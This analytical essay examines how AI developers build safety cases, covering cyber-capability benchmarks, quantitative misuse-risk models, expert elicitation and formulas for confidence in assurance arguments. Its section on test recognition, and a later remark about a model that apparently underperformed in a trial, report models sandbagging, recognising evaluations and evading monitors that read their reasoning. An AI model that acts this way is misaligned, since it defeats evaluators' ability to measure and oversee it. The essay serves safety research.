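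To measure how well AI models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had said that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because models already scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, which therefore could not show a difference. Another reason was that some of the published scores came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Those scores were correct, but Anthropic had released a different version to its partners.

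Benchmarks for finding flaws in source code had no room left to show an improvement, so Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview by practical results. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws only with the side-claim that the organisations searched about as hard as before. That is unlikely, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In curl, heavily checked software that AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

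Results from large companies with generous credits are also weak evidence about the template's data analyst with $1,000. The target is uncertain too. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, it could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The institute grades its challenges by tiers such as "technical non-expert" and "apprentice", which resemble the template's descriptions of attackers. The "apprentice" tier can serve as a threshold only after someone has measured how real apprentices perform, and the same applies to the other tiers.

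### What became of inability arguments

In 2024, developers relied mostly on inability arguments, stated or unstated. Buhl and colleagues expected that more capable systems would need a different argument, either that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. By 2026 this had happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what it could do. In November OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It released both with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

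An argument from safeguards also relies on substitution, because it uses attempts to bypass the safeguards in tests as evidence about attempts by the public. OpenAI's tests showed that both models had become, in some respects, easier to persuade to give forbidden answers, and the company adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

Feakins and colleagues object to judging a finished model by what testers fail to find. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because they don't crash during tests. A model too weak to do harm is an exception, since it is safe even if its developer was careless. But that exception ends when the model becomes able to do harm, and the developer may then have no record of careful design to rely on.

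Inability arguments are still used where the danger is that a model acts against its developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued from eight main claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims the developers did not intend) was low. The first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability claim about models that might have their own reasons to hide what they can do.

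### When a model recognises a test

All the arguments so far assume that a model does in a test what it would do in use. If the model can tell the two situations apart, it could behave better in the test because it expects somebody to check, or it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's explanation that a model with its own aims might sandbag because a low score could improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to sandbag.

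In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Two years later, testers routinely found that models were aware of being tested. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Testers can count only the signs they detect, so their count may be too low. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, although recognising a test does not by itself show that a model changed its behaviour.

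Good's measure of evidence shows how much deliberate failure could weaken an inability argument. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability always fails a test, and a model with the ability fails 5% of the time by chance. A failure is then 20 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. If the capable model recognises the test half of the time and then always fails on purpose, it fails 52.5% of the time, and a failure is only about 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Running more tests of the same kind helps little if the model recognises all of them by the same clues.

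The template's main defence is fine-tuning, because training a model on examples of success should make it hard for the model to keep underperforming. This defence is weaker if the examples are poor or if the model has a way to underperform that the testers have not thought of. More realistic tests also help, but Anthropic cannot be sure how often the model recognises them as tests. Its risk report lists imperfect measurement of test awareness as a limitation and says that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

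### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have begun to examine how developers get from such evidence to a low-risk claim. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change the review's conclusions.

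METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but for different reasons from Anthropic's. It relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or on training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In assurance-case terms, METR accepted the top claim but judged much of the argument for it unsupported.

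Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The validation report for the test oracle had the same weakness. METR's own agreement depends on what the models cannot do, so it might not hold for the next model, and it could already be mistaken if current models are sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

Access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have raised that defeater. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of outside verification is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training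 has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards the structure she wants, but reviewers still have no accepted theory for judging whether the evidence is enough.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk of using AI to automate AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the first version it received of an earlier risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

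## From AI test scores to estimates of expected harm

Even a developer who knew exactly what a model could do would still need to know how many people try to misuse it, how often they try, and how much damage they do when they succeed in order to estimate the expected harm. A numerical risk model puts a figure on each of these. In an assurance case, it would serve as the external theory for a substitution step that replaces a measured claim about a test score with a useful claim about dollars of damage or deaths per year.

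Most of these models are versions of one formula:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success.

In an invented example, twenty criminals each make five attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $20 million. The expected harm is 100 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $100 million a year. A new AI model then does well on a hacking test, and experts judge that it would raise the chance of success to 8%. If nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to $160 million a year.

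The test score informed only one of the four factors, so the estimate depends on a side-claim that the others stay the same. That claim is doubtful, because a tool that makes attacks easier may also attract more criminals. Suppose the AI model is equally likely to make no difference or to triple both the number of attacks and their chance of success. Expected harm is $100 million in the first case and $900 million in the second, for an average of $500 million. An analyst who averages each factor before multiplying gets 200 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and an expected harm of only $400 million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, with little justification. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, since ten factors form 45 pairs.

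The number of attempts can matter more than the score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that refusal tests treat every kind of harmful request as equally common, although real requests differ in frequency by orders of magnitude. If a model wrongly answers 1% of requests about fraud and 1% of requests about poisons, it scores the same on both. But if people make a million requests about fraud and a thousand about poisons, it wrongly answers 10,000 about fraud and ten about poisons.

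### Asking experts what a score means

Nobody has data that link benchmark scores to the success rates of real criminals, so modellers ask experts to estimate the relationship. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this in a two-hour online workshop for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts considered only one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%.

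The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. Murray and colleagues chose five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts to assume this was the hardest challenge an AI model could solve and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model's help. The experts wrote down a figure, discussed it and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

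Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The experts thought the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The experts behind that last range had worked in two groups, and for the hardest challenge their final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a great deal. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which neat, isolated challenges do not capture. Since the members of each group agreed so closely after talking to one another,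 the five figures may amount to little more than two opinions. In the formula, an increase from 25% to 38% multiplies the expected harm by about 1.5, and an increase from 25% to 72%, the first group's average, multiplies it by about 2.9.

Some of the disagreement arose because the question did not specify whether the AI model could solve the challenge once or every time, or how well the company defended itself. But the main dispute was whether the challenges are good proxies for real attacks, and Murray and colleagues conclude that building more challenges of this kind would not resolve it.

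### Nine models of cyberattack

In December 2025 a larger team applied the method to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the chances, and small changes compound. An attack with five steps and a 60% chance at each succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising each chance to 70% more than doubles that, to about 17%. An expert who estimates 70% for every step when the true chance is 60% will therefore overestimate the attack's chance of success by the same factor.

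The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and each could have to make as many as 50 estimates. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method in full and says that a formula for calculating risk directly from capability would be preferable if one were available.

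To combine the answers, a computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result preserves disagreement between the experts. If half expect harm of about $100 million and half expect about $1 billion, the combined distribution has two peaks, whereas the average would be about $550 million, which none of them believes. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time also accounts for experts who are pessimistic about every factor.

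The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. They also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should give a wide range, and Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between the two ran from 0.08, or almost no relation, for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

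For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas, asked each for estimates, and had one human expert look for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the only one where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of what the human experts expected.

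According to the models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm in seven scenarios and reduced it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The reductions are probably in part an artefact. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline is a best guess of 10 attackers within a range from 0 to 100, which gives an average of 23. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might also guess 10, but with a range from 5 to 15, which gives an average of 10. The estimated harm then falls by more than half, although the best guess is still 10. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges like this.

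The formula also needs an average loss per success, but losses with a very heavy tail have no finite average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that experts struggle to account for rare disasters when estimating an average. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defenders do not improve. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

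### From effort to harm

A developer with safeguards has a different kind of measurement, the time people need to get around them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to convert this into expected yearly harm. They keep the basic formula but let the chance of success depend on how long a person works at an attempt:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

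Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards change only p(t). If someone with an unprotected AI assistant could reach a given point in four weeks, and getting the necessary answers past the safeguards takes eight more, that person now needs twelve weeks, and some people will have given up by then.

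The following example keeps 100 attempts a year and $20 million per success, and supposes that half of the people give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. All the figures are invented:

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 4 weeks | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of success after 12 weeks | 8% | 30% | 10% |
| Average chance | 5% | 20% | 7% |
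| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $400 million | $140 million |

Compared with the first column, the assistant adds $300 million in harm without safeguards and $40 million with them. If the developer's limit is $50 million, the protected assistant passes. But if there are 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the added harm doubles to $80 million and the assistant fails, even though the safeguards are just as hard to evade. The developer measured the delay but relied on experts' judgement for the number of attempts, the damage, people's patience and the chance of success without AI.

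Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the conversion and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, which leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They call the conversion a "toy model" with very uncertain parameters, and they warn that if developers choose cautious values for everything, the model will raise alarms about safe systems.

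### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Safeguards can also fail by chance. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and see it refuse them all, while the public sends it billions. By the rule for records without failures, a thousand refusals only put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure.

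For each request they estimate p, the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way if someone sends that request once. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses usually has some small p. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also describes very large losses, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

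log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n requests should have a score that about one request in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and get

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the tenth worst has p = 10⁻⁴ and the worst has p = 10⁻³. Going from the worst request in 100 to the worst in 1,000 reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have p = 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 would have p of about 1 in 49.

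Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest forecasts extrapolated by a factor of almost 1,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by much more than a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

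A deployment can be unsafe even if p is low for every request. If a million requests each have a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 requests.

The forecast can fail if either of two main assumptions is false, both of which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line must stay straight well beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. If one request in 100,000 is of some especially effective kind, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the others. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and the later requests came from the same source, and did not study attackers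 who adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to predict. This training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but typically by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.

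*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with a related method. It used 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrased versions, and randomly assigned 30% of the versions to the test set and the rest to the deployment set. But this split put some version of nearly every request in both sets, so the deployment set contained hardly anything new. The toxic prompts are therefore more relevant evidence for a developer who does not know what the public will ask.

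Even a perfect forecast would cover only the model's outputs. To estimate the resulting harm, the developer also needs to know how many of the people who get a harmful answer would act on it and what damage they would do.

### Whether a safety case should contain such numbers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* sets no numerical limit on risk because Goemans and colleagues think connecting test results to such a limit would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". They admit that a word like "unacceptable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but consider it more honest for now. They would like later work to attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case.

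The modellers at SaferAI answer that if nobody measures risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. They add that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In their own workshop, one group expected the AI model to provide an increase of 13 percentage points, and the other expected 47. If both groups had written that the model would provide "meaningful uplift", nobody would have noticed the difference.

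A qualitative limit also depends on assumptions about attackers and damage. Suppose a developer considers a model acceptable if attacks made with its help succeed no more than 8% of the time. If each successful attack does $20 million of damage, the developer is accepting up to $160 million of expected harm a year at 100 attempted attacks, and up to $1.6 billion at 1,000. A developer who never writes down the number of attacks is still accepting some level of expected harm, but reviewers have no stated assumption to challenge.

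But an assumption can be written down and still be poorly founded, and people tend to repeat a figure without saying where it came from. A board that reads "$160 million" may never learn that the 8% came from five people who had 15 minutes to think about it. Goemans and colleagues are right to worry about this, especially when the figure is just below a limit.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on how people use the numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals and still agree on which safeguard would help most. But to show that risk is below a limit, a developer needs an upper bound, and models that cover only some of the ways to cause harm give something closer to a lower bound. If nine modeled scenarios add up to $500 million, an unmodeled tenth could still bring the total above $1 billion. So the existing models are useful for comparing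 safeguards and locating disagreements, but they cannot yet support the top claim of a safety case. The SaferAI team's warning about its own figures suggests that the two sides disagree less in practice than in principle.

### What anyone has checked

Insurers can test a model of flood risk against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray and others from SaferAI, find that nobody can test models of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources differ so much on the damage that past data make a poor test. As more criminals use AI, it also becomes harder to establish the baseline of how often they would succeed without it.

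Without data on outcomes, a modeller can still vary each input to see how much the result changes, or check whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. These checks can reveal that a model is unreliable, but a model that passes them may still be wrong. The SaferAI team's comparison of simulated and human experts has the same limit, because it compares one set of opinions with another. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in asking language models to estimate how dangerous language models are, particularly if the models learn to recognise when they are taking part in a safety assessment.

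AI models that recognise tests can also distort the measurements that go into a risk model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's criteria for choosing benchmarks to biological risk and collects estimates of how much successive AI models help people. The estimates dip for Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps only because the model recognised the trial and underperformed.

Forecasts of rare outputs are easier to test, because researchers can hold back some of the requests and compare the forecasts with the model's outputs on them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a family of scoring rules for comparing estimates of very small probabilities. The rules can be adjusted to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, which is useful because a forecast that is too low does more damage to a safety case than one that is too high.

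Parts of the cyber models could be tested in a similar way. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios, partly because the simulated experts reasoned that criminals who attacked more often would risk attracting the police. The two hackers from the October 2026 reports each used AI against more than 100 organisations, but two cases cannot refute an estimate about all attackers. Investigators could, however, count attempts per attacker every year and compare the counts with the estimates, without waiting for a catastrophe.

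## How much confidence a substitution step passes on

A risk model may estimate the chance of serious harm at 1 in 1,000 a year while its builders are only 60% confident that the figure is right. Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability inside a claim internal (here, the 1 in 1,000) and confidence in the claim external (here, the 60%).

Barrett and colleagues compare external confidence to trust in a weather forecaster. If one in 20 days forecast as sunny turns out cloudy, listeners can be 95% confident in the next forecast of sun, whatever probabilities the forecast itself states. They also note that a developer can trade confidence in a claim against the probabilities stated within it. A claim that allows a small chance of a large loss is easier to support than "The system poses no cyber risk," a strong claim that deserves little confidence.

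A decision has to take account of both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them as

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the argument supports a failure probability of 1 in a million, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the system would fail once in 1,000 demands if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Tightening the claim to 1 in 10 million would hardly change this figure, but halving the doubt would nearly halve it. Conservative Bayesian inference does a more careful calculation of this kind for systems that may have no faults.

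### Weighing evidence for the useful claim

The natural measure of confidence in a useful claim C, given evidence E, is the probability P(C | E). But this can be high merely because the assessor believed C all along. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore weigh evidence with confirmation measures, which show how much difference it makes. One comes from John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)].

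The measure is positive if the evidence raises confidence in the claim and zero if the evidence is irrelevant. If evidence moves an expert from 0.5 (neutral) to 0.9 (confident), the measure is log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or about 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm", but the maximum from a starting confidence of 0.5 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so the score means little unless the starting confidence is also given.

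By Bayes' theorem, the same measure also equals log [P(E | C) / P(E)], and calculating it this way can reveal inconsistent judgements. If the expert also says that the evidence had an 80% overall chance of turning up, P(E | C) would have to be 1.8 × 0.8, or 1.44. No probability can exceed 1, so at least one of the expert's figures is wrong.

Good's measure, log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)], is also the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on C. In the example, the odds rise from 1 to 9, so the measure is log 9, or about 0.95 in base 10. If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the measure is zero, however confident the assessor is.

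The past-losses argument has almost exactly this weakness. Past attackers did not have today's AI, so the record of their attacks would look much the same whether or not AI will make attacks more damaging. Suppose an assessor gives a record with no loss above $1 billion a 90% chance if future losses will stay below that limit, and an 85% chance if they will not. Good's measure is then about 0.02. The record would raise someone's confidence that the limit will hold from 90% to 90.5%. A board that heard only the 90.5% might think that this confidence came from the loss data.

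Bloomfield and Rushby show the same effect in a model of software testing that uses invented figures. A correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle is poor. A pass raises confidence that the program is correct from about 98.5% to 99.5%. If the developers first check that the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time. Good's measure then nearly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.87, but confidence after a pass rises only to 99.85%.

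Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, but someone who tests positive still has only about a 9% chance of having it. When psychologists ask people for this probability, the average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are instead judging how strongly the test supports the diagnosis.

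An assessor therefore needs to know both the weight of the evidence and the resulting confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures to decide whether evidence is weighty enough to accept, and only then pass P(C | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, up the argument. Barrett and colleagues observe that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for that weight.

### Two rules for a single step

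In a deductive substitution step, the subclaim S and the side-claim W together guarantee the parent claim C. The step therefore justifies at least as much confidence in C as the assessor has that S and W are both true, which is

P(W ∧ S) = P(W) × P(S | W).

If W and S are independent, learning that W is true does not change confidence in S, and the result is the product rule:

P(W) × P(S).

Bloomfield and Rushby also defend this rule without assuming independence. They argue that an assessor judges S as part of a case whose other claims are assumed to be true, so the figure the assessor gives for S is really P(S | W). They accept that some will find this assumption too aggressive.

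For those people they offer a more cautious rule, the sum of doubts. Doubt in a claim is 1 minus confidence in it. The support for C fails only if W is false or S is false, and the chance of at least one of these is no greater than the two doubts added together. Confidence in C is therefore at least

P(W) + P(S) − 1.

This holds whether or not W and S are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. Both rules do assume that the step is deductive.

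In the past-losses argument, S is the claim about the historical record and W is the claim that carries it over to attackers with AI. Take 0.9 for the record, which is generous after NotPetya, and 0.5 for the side-claim:

| Confidence in the record | Confidence in the side-claim | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
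| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Better loss data cannot raise the result above 0.5, because the probability that W and S are both true cannot exceed the probability of W. Under the product rule, tracing unreported losses would add at most five percentage points, whereas evidence that raised the probability of the side-claim, W, to 0.9 would add 36.

A figure of 0.5 is plausible for the side-claim because that claim covers all three gaps between past losses and future harm from attackers with AI. If the doubts were independent, an assessor who was 80% confident about each gap would be only 51% confident about all three.

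Under the rules, 0.45 is the confidence this argument can justify that future attacks will stay below $1 billion. It is not the probability that they will, because they might do so for reasons unrelated to the record, and the assessor who began at 90% presumably had some. A reader who is more confident than 0.45 should be able to say why.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Doubts add up quickly when an argument has more than one step. Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the part of their trial argument for the claim that the developer will take the AI system offline within seven days of a new type of attack. Three of this part's seven components are the evidence for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the system. The other four are a side-claim for each of these and a further side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

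With illustrative figures, such as 60% for the evidence on detection, the product rule gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. They then asked how confident the developer would have to be in each component, if all seven were equal, to reach 95% overall. The two rules require

p⁷ = 0.95 and 7p − 6 = 0.95,

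and both give about 99.3%. If confidence in each component were 95%, the results would be only 70% and 65%.

Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, some of which are forecasts of how executives will behave under pressure. The fragment is also a small part of a larger case, and 95% may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

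Such low results are partly due to the rules themselves, which use only the figures at the bottom of the argument and ignore its structure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 99%, which yields 96%. If every one of those claims rests on a similar step, and so on for four levels, confidence at the top is below 8%. Deleting some of the evidence would raise that figure, so an author could improve the score by being less thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that removing evidence leaves a gap in the reasoning, and that an honest assessor would have less confidence in whatever filled it. That is a fair reply, but the calculation itself does not lower the score when evidence is removed.

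### A panel of language models

The calculation needs a figure for every piece of evidence and every assumption, and experts may give very different figures. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and estimate again. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. They divided 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, among the copies. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points.

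Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and have since resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This result is more impressive because the humans could use more recent information. But it comes from one set of questions, and Barrett and colleagues call the confidence it gives them preliminary.

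They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template was to hold up. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model might defeat fine-tuning. Across ten runs of the procedure, the answers had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This consistency makes the figures reproducible, and Barrett and colleagues count it as an advantage over human experts. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The method also gives more weight to copies whose answers change least between rounds, so a copy that changes its answer for a good reason loses influence.

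Relying on the panel for a safety case also involves a substitution step, from skill at forecasting public events to skill at judging objections to an argument. Nobody can score the panel's 66% for "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure", because that objection may never have a definite answer, whereas a Metaculus question has one by a certain date. In SaferAI's later comparison, simulated and human experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers, which is another reason for caution.

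### Implausible results

The product rule and the sum of doubts are two of many proposals for calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve others for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on one another. Six use theories of evidence that distinguish disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one uses weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' examples, then changed the inputs to see if the results still made sense.

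In one example, the argument for a system's safety is that its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list, and the side-claim is that the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the side-claim from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If a method behaved like this in the past-losses argument, good records could produce high confidence even when the side-claim deserved almost none. In other examples, many strong subclaims outweighed a very weak one that the argument needed.

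Graydon and Holloway list counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques, although Bloomfield and Rushby say the study shows that all twelve can give implausible results. Only two of the techniques came with any empirical assessment. For the rest, the proposers mostly offered a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

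Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods try to check whether an argument is sound and measure how strong it is at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first. They could not accept a side-claim with 0.01% confidence as true, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated the argument's strength. If someone calculated it anyway, multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim would give 0.009%, a much more sensible answer than 86.4%.

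This answers the extreme examples, but Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much confidence a side-claim needs. They reject one at 0.01% and calculate with one at 85%. A side-claim at 0.5 is as likely to be false as true, so the past-losses argument should fail the check for soundness before anyone multiplies 0.9 by 0.5. At 0.8, two careful reviewers might disagree, and the method has no rule for settling the disagreement.

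### The 2025 revision

In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They now choose a formula according to why the subclaims support the parent. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, some of the possible results are:

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
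| All are necessary, and their relationship is unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part | Average | 0.85 |
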